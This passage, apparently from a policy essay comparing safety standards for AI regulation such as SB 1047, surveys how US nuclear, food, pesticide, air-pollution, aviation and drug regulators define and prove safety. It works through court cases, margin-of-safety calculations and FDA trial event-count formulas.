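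The D.C. Circuit's *North Anna Environmental Coalition v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1976) shows what such assurance can involve. A power company was already building two reactors in Virginia, with two more planned, when geologists found a fault in the rock beneath the site. The Commission's rules turned the general fear of earthquakes into a specific question, which was whether the fault was "capable". A fault was capable if it had any of three features:

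- movement at or near the surface at least once in the past 35,000 years, or repeated movement in the past 500,000
- a direct link to earthquakes that instruments had recorded
- a structural connection to another capable fault, such that movement on one could be expected to accompany movement on the other

The best evidence came from saprolite, a soft material that forms as rock weathers in place. The fault ran up through a thick layer of it, so any movement after the saprolite formed would have left marks. Geologists found none, even under a microscope. The most cautious dating method put the saprolite they examined at over 500,000 years old. A mineral in cracks that cut across the fault was at least 250 million years old, which suggested that the fault had been still for far longer. The company therefore had positive evidence that the fault was stable, as well as an absence of recorded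 earthquakes.

The citizens' group that opposed the plant argued that the company had to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt. The court disagreed for three reasons. The Commission would have stated such a strict standard clearly if it had wanted one. Its rules required operation "without undue risk", which allows some risk. That standard would also have burdened applicants too heavily, given the limited precision of earthquake science.

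The second reason mixes two of the choices in an exclusion standard. "Undue risk" sets the threshold (how much danger the law permits), while "reasonable assurance" sets how sure the regulator must be that the plant stays below it. A law could permit some risk and still demand near-certainty that the plant stays within that limit. The court's other two reasons are better arguments for a lower standard of proof.

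*North Anna* establishes that reasonable assurance requires less than proof beyond a reasonable doubt, but it leaves the exact standard open. The board that first heard the evidence had equated reasonable assurance with "a clear preponderance of the evidence", which is more than a bare likelihood. The appeal board declined to choose a standard because the saprolite evidence would have satisfied any of them, and the court agreed.

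In practice, reasonable assurance is judged largely by compliance with detailed rules. In *Citizens for Safe Power v. NRC* (1975), the D.C. Circuit held that the Commission did not have to make a separate finding of reasonable assurance beyond its safety regulations and its environmental review. According to the law review article *Nuclear Power Plant Licensing*, an applicant that complies with the regulations is presumed to have provided reasonable assurance. An opponent must then point to circumstances that cast doubt on that presumption. A developer in a field without such regulations would have to make the whole case for reasonable assurance itself.

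The Commission also acknowledged in its rules on where to build reactors how little experience it had. It called the rules an "interim guide" and required safeguards to reflect "the lack of certainty that only experience can provide". At North Anna, the engineers assumed in their design that the strongest historical earthquake in the surrounding geological region, which struck Wilmington, Delaware, in 1871, could recur at the site. The company also had to install instruments to detect tremors, although investigators had called the chance of the plant's new lake reactivating the fault "vanishingly small".

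These precautions mattered in August 2011, when a magnitude 5.8 earthquake struck about 11 miles from the plant and shook it harder than the design had assumed. Both working reactors shut down safely, and inspectors found no serious damage. The earthquake occurred on a different fault, so the company's evidence about the one under the reactors may have been correct. But proof that one source of danger is absent does not rule out others, and the plant's engineering margins had to cover those.

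Nuclear law also dealt early with how to make decisions before there is anything to test. In the 1961 case, the Supreme Court allowed the government to license a reactor's construction before it reached a final conclusion about safety, but the company still needed a full safety finding before it could operate the reactor.

### Reasonable certainty of no harm

The test for food additives comes closest to literally requiring proof of safety. *§ 170.3 Definitions*, in the US government's online code of regulations (eCFR), defines "safe" as "a reasonable certainty in the minds of competent scientists" that a substance is not harmful. It also states that science cannot establish "the absolute harmlessness of the use of any substance" with complete certainty. The test therefore requires justified confidence, and expert opinion determines what is justified.

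A company seeking approval for an additive must use data to persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the additive is safe. The FDA considers how much of the substance people will probably consume, the combined effect of related substances in their diet, and the safety factors that experts recognize as appropriate. If the results are inconclusive, the company cannot win approval by showing that it tested carefully, even though careful testing might satisfy a duty of reasonable care.

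The definition is also limited to "the conditions of its intended use". The maker of a sweetener doesn't have to show that it is harmless to someone who eats far more of it than intended, or that nobody could turn it into a poison. SB 1047's first version was stricter, since developers had to consider modification and criminal misuse by strangers. The food test is therefore an imperfect model for an AI law, even though both seem to require similar confidence in the absence of harm.

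Congress adopted nearly the same words for pesticides in 1996. The EPA can allow a residue on food only if there is "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result from aggregate exposure" to it. Aggregate exposure includes food and other routes, such as drinking water and use around the home. If a residue fails the test, farmers' need for the chemical ordinarily cannot justify allowing it.

In 2007, environmental groups asked the EPA to ban residues of the insecticide chlorpyrifos on food because of evidence that it might harm children's developing brains. Ten years later the agency refused because it considered the science unresolved and wanted more study. In *League of United Latin American Citizens v. Regan* (2021), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the law did not allow this. If the EPA could not find a reasonable certainty of no harm, it had to change or revoke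 its limits on the residues.

The EPA revoked all of them that August. In 2023 another appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, set the revocation aside because the agency had not properly considered keeping the limits for a smaller group of crops. Under the strict test, the EPA could therefore respond to uncertainty with a total ban or by reducing exposure until the remaining uses passed.

In both the benzene and the chlorpyrifos cases, regulators were uncertain about a substance's effects at low doses. The stricter limit on benzene failed under this uncertainty because OSHA had to show a risk, while the same kind of uncertainty counted against the use of chlorpyrifos because the law required a finding of safety. Where the law placed the burden of proof mattered more than any difference in meaning between "significant" and "reasonable".

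### Whether "reasonable" gives fair notice

Courts have long accepted laws that use words like "reasonable", although companies often object that they cannot obey a law if they have to guess what it requires. The objection has some basis in the US Constitution, under which a criminal law is void if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), officers of a turpentine company argued that the crime of restraining trade was too vague because it depended on whether the restraint was undue. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes replied that a person's legal fate often depends on judging a matter of degree the same way a jury later does. For example, a driver who kills someone may be guilty of manslaughter or of nothing, depending on how dangerous the driving was.

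Holmes's reply has limits. In *United States v. L. Cohen Grocery Co.* (1921), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to charge an "unjust or unreasonable" price for necessities. People had no agreed standard for a fair price for sugar, whereas they had shared experience of dangerous driving. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Court struck down a sentencing rule that required judges to estimate the risk posed by an imagined typical version of a crime. It added that it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what someone actually did.

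These cases suggest that a vague word is least open to challenge when it applies to real conduct and people have experience to draw on. A duty to assess a finished AI model with care would meet the first condition fairly well. A duty to exclude hazards in a model that nobody has trained yet would meet both conditions less well, so a developer would have a stronger objection that it is too vague. The duty would not necessarily be unconstitutional, because courts tolerate more vagueness in civil rules for businesses than in criminal ones.

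Agency guidance can supply much of the missing detail. HSE estimates that it makes most of its judgments by comparing what an employer does with established good practice, such as an approved code. An employer that follows good practice seldom has to calculate risks and costs explicitly, although its legal duty remains. The Commission's definition of a capable fault similarly made "reasonable assurance" more specific. But guidance depends on accumulated experience. HSE requires an explicit assessment where no relevant good practice exists, as is the case for a company with a new technology.

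Vague standards can also make companies and regulators too cautious. The UK government argues that the nuclear industry has become too cautious in interpreting what risk is acceptable. It cites guidance that sets a target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for the public's radiation dose from nuclear sites. The average person in Britain receives 130 times as much, 2.6 millisieverts a year, from all sources. The government also complains that safety cases, the structured arguments operators write to show that a plant is safe, have become excessively detailed. Operators have reason to add detail if they fear that a regulator will fault them in hindsight.

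### Who decides what the words mean after Loper Bright

Under *Chevron* deference, a rule the Supreme Court established in 1984, American courts usually accepted a federal agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if the reading was reasonable. The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they can give weight to an agency's experience.

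The effect on words like "reasonable" is smaller than it first appears, because the Court recognized that Congress sometimes deliberately leaves a decision to an agency. It mentioned "appropriate" and "reasonable" as examples of terms that give an agency flexibility. A judge then has to find the limits of the agency's authority and check that the agency reasoned properly within them. Whether "safe" means "risk-free" is a question of interpretation, which Stevens answered in the Benzene case without deferring to OSHA. Within the limits he set, the agency can largely judge for itself whether a one-in-2,000 risk of death is significant.

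*North Anna* would probably survive on the same reasoning. The D.C. Circuit deferred to the Commission partly because Congress had given it unusually broad responsibility. The court also deferred to the Commission's reading of its own regulations, under a separate doctrine that *Loper Bright* left in place. The Supreme Court had already narrowed that doctrine in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), so a court today would first have to find the definition of a capable fault genuinely ambiguous. *Loper Bright* also left standing earlier decisions that had relied on *Chevron*.

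Two rulings from 2025 support this division of work. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, which concerned the environmental review of a proposed railway in Utah, the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to an agency's choices about how far to investigate. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, it upheld a telephone subsidy program against the kind of objection that Rehnquist had raised in the Benzene case. The majority held that Congress had given the agency enough direction by requiring "sufficient" funding, which it read as setting both a minimum and a maximum. Having accepted "sufficient" as a limit, the Court has little reason to reject "reasonable" as one.

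*Loper Bright* interpreted a federal statute on administrative procedure, so it does not bind state courts applying state law. California's courts already decided for themselves what a statute meant, and gave an agency's view more or less weight depending on the agency's expertise and how carefully it had reached that view. If SB 1047 had become law, a judge or jury in a suit by the state's Attorney General would have had to decide what reasonable care required of an AI developer, with few earlier cases to follow.

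## Margins of safety in air, food and pesticide law

The closest American parallels to SB 1047's other key phrase, "a reasonable margin for safety", are in environmental law. Congress put two margins of safety into the Clean Air Act in 1970, and the EPA has had to turn them into numbers since. Food and pesticide regulators have faced the same problem and tried both total bans and fixed tenfold margins.

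### "Adequate" and "ample" margins

The "adequate margin of safety" applies to common air pollutants such as lead, ozone and fine particles. The EPA limits their concentrations in outdoor air to levels "requisite to protect the public health" with that margin. The "ample margin of safety" applies to hazardous pollutants, which can cause death or serious irreversible illness. For these, the agency limits emissions from factories and other sources.

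Congress defined neither phrase. In *Lead Industries Ass'n v. EPA*, Chief Judge Wright (1980) relied on a 1970 Senate report, which explained that health standards need margins to protect people from "hazards which research has not yet identified". An adequate margin therefore covers harms that scientists have missed or whose importance they still dispute.

The ample margin has the same purpose, but the EPA has mostly applied it to a narrower problem. Judge Bork (1987), in *Natural Resources Defense Council Inc v. US Environmental Protection Agency*, noted that every pollutant the agency had listed or planned to list as hazardous, except mercury, was a carcinogen with no known safe level. The EPA knew that these substances caused cancer, but not how much they caused at doses too low for anyone to measure the effect. In an earlier decision on identical words in a water pollution law, the D.C.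 Circuit had said that an ample margin should be greater than a "normal" or "adequate" one.

### How the EPA calculated a limit for lead

In 1978 the EPA limited lead in outdoor air to 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre, averaged over three months, and the lead industry challenged the limit in *Lead Industries*. The agency had calculated the limit from a safe level of lead in the blood of children aged one to five, the group it considered most sensitive. Lead begins to disturb the production of haem, which carries oxygen, at 15 to 20 micrograms per decilitre of a child's blood. Symptoms of anaemia appear at about 40, and subtle damage to the nervous system at about 50. The EPA treated 30 as the highest safe level for an individual child. The table shows the rest of its calculation, with blood levels in micrograms per decilitre.

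| Step | EPA's figure |
|---|---|
| Highest safe level in one child's blood | 30 |
| Share of children to keep below that level | 99.5 percent |
| Average level among all children that would achieve this | 15 |
| Amount from food, dust and other sources besides air | 12 |
| Amount left for lead from air | 3 |
| Limit for air, if each microgram per cubic metre adds 2 to the blood level | 1.5 |

The EPA acknowledged a safety margin in two of these figures, the 30 and the 99.5 percent. Protecting 99.5 percent of children still left out about 100,000 of the country's roughly 20 million children under five.

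Small changes in the early steps had a large effect on the result, because the agency relied on a small difference between two larger numbers. The Lead Industries Association asked why the safe level was 30 and not, say, 35. If the spread of levels among children stayed the same, a safe level of 35 would have allowed an average of 17.5. That would have left 5.5 for air and produced a limit of 2.75, nearly double the actual limit.

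St. Joe Minerals, a lead producer, argued that the EPA should have considered cost when it decided how large a margin was adequate. The D.C. Circuit found no support for this argument in the Act. It quoted a Senate committee's conclusion that existing polluters should meet the standard or close down.

The association also argued that the agency could act only on effects that were clearly harmful. A laboratory could detect disturbed haem production before a doctor would notice any illness. Wright answered that Congress had required a margin partly because experts disagree about the medical significance of such effects. The agency therefore needed evidence to support its view, but not a medical consensus.

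The Reagan administration proposed repealing the adequate margin of safety provision (Environmental Law Reporter, 1981), but Congress kept it.

Later research suggested that the 1978 margin for lead was too small, although it was meant to protect children from hazards that research had not yet identified. In 2008 the EPA cut the limit for lead to 0.15 micrograms per cubic metre, a tenth of the old one, because studies had linked much lower exposures to losses in children's intelligence. Wright had observed that margins in air standards often proved very modest or nonexistent once new studies appeared.

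### Vinyl chloride and the two steps

Vinyl chloride is a gas used to make plastics, and it causes a rare liver cancer. When the EPA first regulated it in the 1970s, scientists could not identify a safe level of exposure. The agency thought it could provide an ample margin of safety either by banning all emissions, which might close the industry, or by requiring the best available control technology. It chose the technology, which it expected to cut emissions by 95 percent. It had estimated that uncontrolled plants caused up to 20 cancers a year among the 4.6 million people living around them, so the standard would leave at most about one a year.

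The EPA proposed stricter rules in 1977 but withdrew them in 1985, and the Natural Resources Defense Council sued. The group argued that the EPA had to set the limit at zero whenever it could not find a safe level. The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument in the *Vinyl Chloride* decision. Bork reasoned that an ample margin would be a meaningless standard for carcinogens if any uncertainty required a ban. The EPA had calculated that a zero limit for all such pollutants would end steelmaking, oil refining, and coal and nuclear power generation. Bork thought Congress could not have intended this without any member mentioning it. He also relied on the Supreme Court's statement in the 1980 Benzene case that "safe" does not mean "risk-free".

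The court also rejected the EPA's method because the agency had never decided whether the risk remaining under its standard was acceptable. At the hearing, a judge asked about a pollutant known to cause harm at 100 parts per million. The agency's lawyer replied that the EPA could allow 99 parts per million if no better technology existed and a lower limit would cost far too much. A limit that close to a level known to cause harm does not provide a safety margin in any ordinary sense.

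Bork therefore divided the decision into two steps. The EPA must first decide, considering only health, what level of emissions is safe, meaning that its risk is acceptable. If no level is acceptable, the limit must be zero. The agency may then set the limit below the safe level to provide an ample margin, and at this step it may consider cost and technical feasibility.

In the second step, the EPA adds a margin to allow for uncertainty in the first. Regulators usually estimate the risk of a low dose by drawing a straight line down from the effects of high doses. Suppose that 1,000 parts per million of a gas causes cancer in one worker in ten. The line predicts one case per 10,000 people at 1 part per million, and some cases at every level above zero. Bork pointed out that it does so "because of the rules of arithmetic rather than because of any knowledge". The true risk at low doses might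 be much smaller than the line implies, or larger, so the EPA has to judge how far to trust the estimate when it sets the margin.

Under *Vinyl Chloride* and *Lead Industries*, the EPA may consider cost when it sets an "ample" margin of safety but not when it sets an "adequate" one, even though "ample" sounds more protective. Bork explained the difference by the structure of the Act, which ties limits for common pollutants to scientific documents about health but places no similar restriction on limits for hazardous ones. The difference is smaller than it looks, because the EPA may use cost to decide how far below the safe level to reduce emissions, but not to justify emissions above that level.

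### One in 10,000 and one in a million

The Los Angeles Times (1989) described the EPA's new benzene rules as the agency's first attempt to satisfy the 1987 decision. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989) set a number for each step.

In the first step, the agency imagines a person who lives where its model predicts the highest concentration and breathes that air 24 hours a day for 70 years. It presumes that the risk is acceptable if this person's added chance of cancer is no more than about 1 in 10,000. In the second step, it tries to bring as many people as possible to a lifetime risk of about 1 in 1 million or less.

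The EPA considered simpler rules, including a limit of one cancer case a year and a strict limit of 1 in 1 million for the most exposed person, but decided that no single number was enough. A factory that exposes ten million people to a risk of 1 in 100,000 would meet an individual limit of 1 in 10,000, although the agency would expect it to cause 100 cancers over their lifetimes. The agency therefore also considers how many people are exposed, how strong the evidence is and whether the pollutant causes other illnesses. It can find a risk unacceptable even if the most exposed person's risk is below 1 in 10,000.

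The first number already contains a safety margin, since hardly anyone spends 70 years at the point of highest exposure. The EPA described its estimate as an upper bound that the true risk was unlikely to exceed, but warned that it could not make all such estimates with the same confidence. A risk of 1 in 10,000 from a proven human carcinogen carries more weight than the same figure for a chemical that has caused tumours only in a few animal studies.

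Two of the agency's decisions illustrate the second step. Plants that made ethylbenzene and styrene, which are ingredients of plastics, exposed their closest neighbours to an estimated risk of 2 in 100,000. The EPA expected the plants to cause about one cancer nationwide every 300 years. Further controls would have reduced emissions by less than 1 percent and cost about $200,000 a year, or over $6 billion for each cancer prevented, and the agency did not require them. Benzene storage tanks, by contrast, might have posed a risk as high as 4 in 10,000. The EPA required better controls, which it expected to reduce the highest risk to 3 in 100,000.

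The most exposed person's risk did not fall to 1 in 1 million in either case, but the risk for over 99 percent of the people within 50 kilometres of the regulated sources did. The ample margin therefore gave nearly all of a plant's neighbours more protection than the few who lived closest to it.

Congress reorganized the program in 1990 and referred to the 1989 benzene rule in the amended statute. The EPA now sets technology-based standards first, then checks whether the remaining risk requires stricter ones, as EPA (2006) explained in a proposal on chemical plants. In 2008 the D.C. Circuit confirmed that the agency did not have to reduce every person's risk to 1 in 1 million.

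### The Supreme Court on the adequate margin

In 1997 the EPA tightened its limits for ozone and fine particles, and truckers, other companies and three states challenged them. They argued that the agency should have considered cost, and that Congress had given it so little guidance that it was in effect making law. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments in *Whitman v. American Trucking Assns., Inc.* (2001). Justice Antonin Scalia described the EPA's task as finding the highest concentration that public health can tolerate, lowering it to provide an adequate margin of safety, and setting the limit there, without considering cost.

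The challengers argued that strict limits could themselves damage health by closing factories and impoverishing workers. Scalia accepted that this was "unquestionably true" but found that Congress had dealt with the problem elsewhere in the Act. For example, Congress allowed the EPA to extend some deadlines, and states can consider cost when deciding which sources must reduce emissions.

The Supreme Court also restricted the size of the margin. It read "requisite" to mean "sufficient, but not more than necessary", so the EPA cannot keep lowering a limit just because a lower one would be safer.

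This is hard to apply to ozone and fine particles, which may do some harm at any concentration above zero, so the agency has to decide how much harm is tolerable. The lower court had objected that the EPA could not explain "how much is too much". Scalia replied that Congress did not have to supply a precise answer.

That reply settled the constitutional question but left the EPA in an awkward position, because the agency may not consider cost, the most obvious reason to stop short of zero. Justice Stephen Breyer suggested in a separate opinion that the EPA could instead consider what risks people ordinarily accept and whether reducing a pollutant would create other dangers to health. The challengers suspected that the agency secretly considered cost anyway. Scalia answered that if anyone could prove it, a court would have to strike down the limit.

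### The Delaney Clause and a threshold of zero

Congress banned cancer-causing food additives rather than requiring a margin of safety for them. The Delaney Clause of 1958 forbids the FDA to approve an additive if tests show that it causes cancer in people or animals, however small the risk. Regulators therefore don't have to estimate risks at low doses, which is attractive because those estimates are so unreliable. Congress adopted a similar clause for colour additives in 1960.

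*Public Citizen v. Young* (1987) showed how strict the clause was. The FDA had approved two dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, for cosmetics, although both had caused cancer in animals. It relied on a scientific panel's estimates of the lifetime cancer risk, which the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported as 1 in 9 million for Red No. 19 and 1 in 19 billion for Orange No. 17. At the risk estimated for the orange dye, everyone in the world could have used it for life with less than one expected case of cancer. The FDA called such a risk "so trivial as to be effectively no risk".

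The D.C. Circuit held, "with some reluctance", that the clause contained no exception for trivial risks. Three months earlier, the same court had refused in *Vinyl Chloride* to read the Clean Air Act as requiring zero emissions. The rulings differ because the laws are worded differently. The Clean Air Act's phrase "ample margin of safety" requires judgment about how much risk to accept, whereas the clause left no room for that judgment because it banned anything that causes cancer in animals.

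The clause also covered some pesticides. The law could treat a residue as a food additive if processing made it more concentrated, for example when tomatoes were turned into paste. The EPA had tried to allow residues with a negligible cancer risk. In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), the Ninth Circuit held that the agency could not do so for four pesticides that had caused cancer in animals.

Critics of the clause had two strong arguments. First, the clause could keep a newer pesticide with a tiny cancer risk off the market while farmers continued to use an older one that was more dangerous in other ways. Second, it became stricter as laboratory methods improved, because a threshold of zero depends in practice on what scientists can detect. Chemists learned to detect ever smaller traces, and toxicologists ran more sensitive animal tests, so more substances fell under the ban even though the substances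 had not changed.

In 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause. Residues in raw and processed foods must now meet the same test, a reasonable certainty of no harm, with an added tenfold safety margin for infants and children. The clause still applies to additives. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of Red No. 3, a dye in sweets and other foods, because it causes cancer in male rats. The agency said the dye causes those tumours through a hormonal process specific to rats, but the clause still required it to withdraw approval.

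### Dividing by ten three times

For harms other than cancer, toxicologists usually set a limit by dividing a dose that had no visible effect on animals. Suppose rats that eat 5 milligrams of a pesticide per kilogram of body weight every day stay healthy, while rats on the next higher dose do not. The regulator divides the 5 by 10 because people may be more sensitive than rats, by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others, and by a third 10 to protect children:

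5 ÷ (10 × 10 × 10) = 0.005 milligrams per kilogram a day

The limit for a child who weighs 15 kilograms would therefore be 0.075 milligrams a day. If the child ate half a kilogram of apples with a residue of 0.2 milligrams per kilogram, the dose would be 0.1 milligrams, which is over the limit. Without the children's factor, the limit would be 0.75 milligrams, and the dose would be well below it.

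The starting dose is uncertain. If 20 rats show no effect, the true rate of harm at that dose could be as high as about 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The starting dose also depends on which doses the researchers chose to test.

The number ten began as a rule of thumb. In the 1950s, two FDA scientists, Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh, proposed a combined factor of 100 for species and human variation. Later research has supported parts of it. Small animals generally clear chemicals from their bodies faster than large ones, and the difference follows body weight fairly predictably. The usual formula takes the fourth root of the ratio of body weights, which gives about 4 for a 70-kilogram person and a 250-gram rat. The EPA often uses this calculation, which is based on data from many species, for the species difference. It then multiplies the result by about 3, a mostly conventional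 value, in case human tissue is also more sensitive.

The World Health Organization similarly divides each factor of ten into two parts, one for how much of the chemical reaches the affected tissue and one for how the tissue responds. For species differences, the parts are 4 and 2.5. If measurements show that people and rats have the same concentration of the chemical in their blood after the same dose, a regulator can replace the 4 with 1. In the example above, the total factor would fall from 1,000 to 250 and the limit would rise to 0.02 milligrams per kilogram.

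Congress chose the tenfold factor for children to account for possible unusual sensitivity before or after birth and for gaps in the data on toxicity and exposure. The EPA may use a different factor only if "reliable data" show that it will be safe for infants and children. Such data can include studies that dose pregnant animals and their young and find no effects below the doses that harm adults. If nobody has done such studies, the factor stays, which gives pesticide companies a reason to pay for them. If the factor were dropped when evidence was missing, companies would benefit from not doing the studies.

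The agency must also explain any departure from the factor. According to Justia's summary of *Natural Res. Def. Council v. EPA* (2011), a case about the insecticide DDVP, the court set aside part of an EPA order because the agency had omitted the factor from some of its risk assessments without explanation.

Regulators and scientists can disagree about which data are good enough. In 2023 the EPA proposed to drop the factor for acephate, another insecticide. It relied heavily on tests of cells in laboratory dishes, which found little sign that acephate disturbs brain development. But cells in a dish don't reproduce much of what happens in a growing brain, so a negative result is weak evidence unless the tests could have detected the harm that the factor covers.

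### Why an aircraft wing needs only 1.5

American and European rules for airliners use a much smaller factor. Engineers calculate the limit load, the greatest load they expect the aircraft to meet in service. The structure must support 1.5 times that load for at least three seconds without failing.

A manufacturer can check this by bending the wing of a full-size aircraft until it breaks. Boeing did so with the 777 in 1995, and the wing broke at 154 percent of the limit load. An Airbus A380 wing broke in 2006 at about 145 percent, just short of the requirement, and Airbus strengthened the design. Toxicologists cannot do the equivalent experiment on people, so they have to infer the dangerous dose from another species. Most of the factor of 1,000 covers errors in that inference.

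The aircraft rules also address some uncertainties separately instead of covering them all with a single factor. For a critical part with no backup, engineers must assume a material strength that, with 95 percent confidence, at least 99 percent of samples would exceed. A fitting that joins two parts needs an extra factor of 1.15, which brings the total to about 1.7. The manufacturer can omit this extra factor if it has proved the fitting's strength in realistic load tests. Good evidence therefore removes a specific part of the margin, as it does with the children's factor.

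The figure of 1.5 is partly a convention, which American regulators adopted in the 1930s. Decades of experience have since supported it, and extra weight burns more fuel, so manufacturers would object if the figure were clearly too high. Engineers use larger margins for structures they cannot see or test as well, such as the Hubby Bridge.

### Policy choices that look like science

Critics complain that safety margins let regulators present policy choices as scientific findings, and the lead case supports this complaint. The EPA first proposed its limit of 1.5 because it believed harm to children began at a blood level of 15. In the final rule it raised that figure to 30 but changed its statistical method, and the limit again came out at 1.5. The industry suspected that the agency had chosen the limit first. The court found that the EPA had adequately explained the new method, which the industry's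 own experts had endorsed. But a reader who saw only the final limit could not have known how much it depended on studies of children's blood and how much on a decision about how many children to protect.

The D.C. Circuit replied that a scientific judgment about conflicting evidence differs from an allowance for safety, though it conceded that no bright line separates them. It required an agency to identify its policy choices and give reasons for them. This is a fair answer to the claim that the choices are illegitimate, because Congress had assigned them to the EPA, but it is less convincing on transparency. St. Joe Minerals had proposed that the agency first state the highest level that protects health and then subtract a margin, so that everyone could see the margin's size. The court held that the EPA could build the margin into earlier steps instead. The agency had a practical reason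 to do so, since children took in lead from several sources, but the company's method would have made the policy choice easier to find.

Critics also object that margins compound. In the case over the lead standard, the industry counted four margins in one calculation and argued that Congress had authorized a "margin" of safety, not "margins". The court did not think the plural mattered, as long as each step was reasonable.

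The mathematical version of the objection is stronger. Suppose that each of the three uncertainties in the pesticide example typically calls for a factor of 3, and that a factor of 10 is enough for 95 percent of chemicals. If the three are independent and each follow a bell-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale, as toxicologists usually assume, few chemicals will be unusually bad in all three ways. A total factor of about 220 would then be enough for 95 percent of chemicals, and a factor of 1,000 for about 99.8 percent. A regulator who wanted 95 percent confidence but used a factor of 1,000 would have set the limit more than four times too low.

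That result assumes that the uncertainties are independent. They are correlated if the chemicals that are unusually toxic to people compared with rats are also the ones to which some people and children are unusually sensitive. If the correlation is perfect, the full factor of 1,000 covers only 95 percent. Regulators seldom have enough data to know how strong the correlation is. The calculation also leaves out harms that nobody has tested for, and the history of lead suggests that these can use up a margin that looked generous. Regulators should therefore estimate the combined effect of their margins, but the objection does not show that the total is usually too large.

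### The EPA's margins in 2025 and 2026

The main legal tests have survived, but the EPA has moved to loosen several limits that depend on them. In February 2024 it lowered the annual limit for fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre, after concluding that 12 no longer protected health with an adequate margin. In November 2025, under new leadership, it asked the D.C. Circuit to strike down the lower limit, arguing that it had not done the thorough scientific review the Act requires. Under *Whitman*, the EPA cannot justify a looser limit by the cost of meeting a stricter one, so its case has to rest on science or procedure.

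In January 2026 the EPA also stopped assigning a dollar value to the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone when it analyses the economic effects of new rules. This cannot lawfully change the national limits for those pollutants, but it could weaken the case for rules in which the agency does weigh costs.

In July 2025 President Trump gave dozens of chemical plants and medical sterilization facilities two more years to comply with hazardous-pollutant standards that the EPA had tightened in 2024 partly to reduce cancer risks from ethylene oxide. The Clean Air Act allows such exemptions if the necessary technology is unavailable and national security requires them. An ample margin of safety remains the legal test, but the exempted facilities do not yet have to meet the limits the EPA derived from it.

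The CLEAR Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in 2025, would let the EPA consider whether a limit for a common pollutant is attainable when setting it, which *Lead Industries* and *Whitman* forbid.

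## How drug and device regulators decide that a harm has been ruled out

Environmental regulators build most of their margins into the limit. Drug regulators also specify how strong a company's evidence must be before they accept that a medicine does not cause a particular harm. The FDA has set numerical standards for this evidence for two harms: heart attacks among people who take diabetes drugs, and a heart rhythm disturbance. For most medical devices that need its clearance, the FDA relies on comparison with a device already on the market.

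### Two limits for diabetes drugs

People with type 2 diabetes have too much sugar in their blood and a higher risk of heart disease than usual. Companies used to win approval for new diabetes drugs mainly by showing that the drugs lowered blood sugar, but some of these drugs seemed to harm the heart. FDA (2018) described the main examples in a background paper for the agency's advisers. In trials of muraglitazar, 35 of 2,374 patients on the drug died or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 9 of 1,351 in the comparison groups, a relative risk of about 2.2. A 2007 analysis of 42 trials suggested that rosiglitazone, which was already on the market, raised the risk of a heart attack by 43 percent.

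The FDA responded with a guidance document, *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008). Before approval, a company had to show that the upper bound of the 95 percent confidence interval for relative cardiovascular risk was below 1.8. If the bound was between 1.3 and 1.8, the FDA could still approve the drug, but the company would generally have to run another trial afterwards to show that it was below 1.3. If the bound was already below 1.3 before approval, the company generally didn't need the second trial.

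Guidance does not bind companies, but the FDA applied these limits to every new drug for type 2 diabetes, including drugs that had shown no sign of harming the heart. Most of its advisers had favoured a single limit, somewhere between 1.2 and 1.4. Setting two limits let patients use a drug while the evidence accumulated, and the company bore the burden of proof at both stages.

The guidance also warned that an estimated ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper bound was below 1.8. With an estimate of 1.5 and an upper bound of 1.8, the lower bound would be about 1.25, so the data would be good evidence that the drug was harmful.

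### How many heart attacks a trial needs

The two limits determine how many events a trial must record. An event is usually a heart attack, a stroke or a death from heart disease. The standard calculation uses the hazard ratio, which compares how quickly events occur in the two groups. *6 choose 4* (Yung, Rufibach and colleagues, 2024) describes the approximation behind it, in which the logarithm of the estimated ratio follows a bell-shaped curve around its true value with a variance of 1/(π(1 − π)d). Here d is the number of events and π is the share of patients who take the drug. If half take it, the variance is 4/d and the standard error is 2/√d.

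A company wants to meet two conditions. The first is that the upper bound falls below the limit R:

ln(estimated ratio) + 1.96 × 2/√d < ln R

The second is that a harmless drug should have a 90 percent chance of passing. If the true ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and 90 percent of trials will produce an estimate whose logarithm is below 1.28 × 2/√d. The trial is therefore just large enough when

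(1.96 + 1.28) × 2/√d = ln R

which gives

d = 4(1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln R)²

With the unrounded values of 1.96 and 1.28, a limit of 1.8 requires 122 events and a limit of 1.3 requires 611. Companies planned their trials around these event counts. SUSTAIN-6, a trial of the diabetes drug semaglutide, had to continue until at least 122 patients had an event. *Rationale, design, and baseline characteristics* (Rosenstock, Perkovic and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial of another diabetes drug, linagliptin, that was to continue until 611 patients had an event. The trial enrolled 6,980 people in 27 countries.

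The stricter limit requires five times as many events because the formula squares the logarithm of the limit. The number of events also rises if the groups are unequal in size. Under the general formula in *Imbalanced Randomization in Clinical Trials* (2018), giving the drug to two thirds of the patients would raise the first requirement from 122 events to 137.

With 122 events, a drug passes the first limit if its estimated ratio is below about 1.26, so a drug that truly raised the risk by 30 percent would have about a 44 percent chance of passing. It would have only a 2.5 percent chance of passing the second limit, but patients would have been taking it for years by then.

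A trial needs many more events to clear a drug whose true ratio is close to the limit. If the true ratio was 1.1, a company would need about 1,500 events for a 90 percent chance of showing that it was below 1.3. A company confident that its drug reduced the risk by 20 percent could plan for only 64 events to show that the ratio was below 1.8. The rule thus required the fewest events for the safest drugs, which is a sensible incentive, although the company had to guess the true ratio before it started.

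Yung and colleagues generalize the calculation to cancer trials in which so few patients die that it is hard to tell whether a treatment shortens lives. They identify six quantities:

- the increase in deaths that would be unacceptable
- the effect the treatment probably has
- the number of deaths in the trial
- the estimated ratio at which the treatment passes
- the chance of passing a harmful treatment
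- the chance of failing a good one

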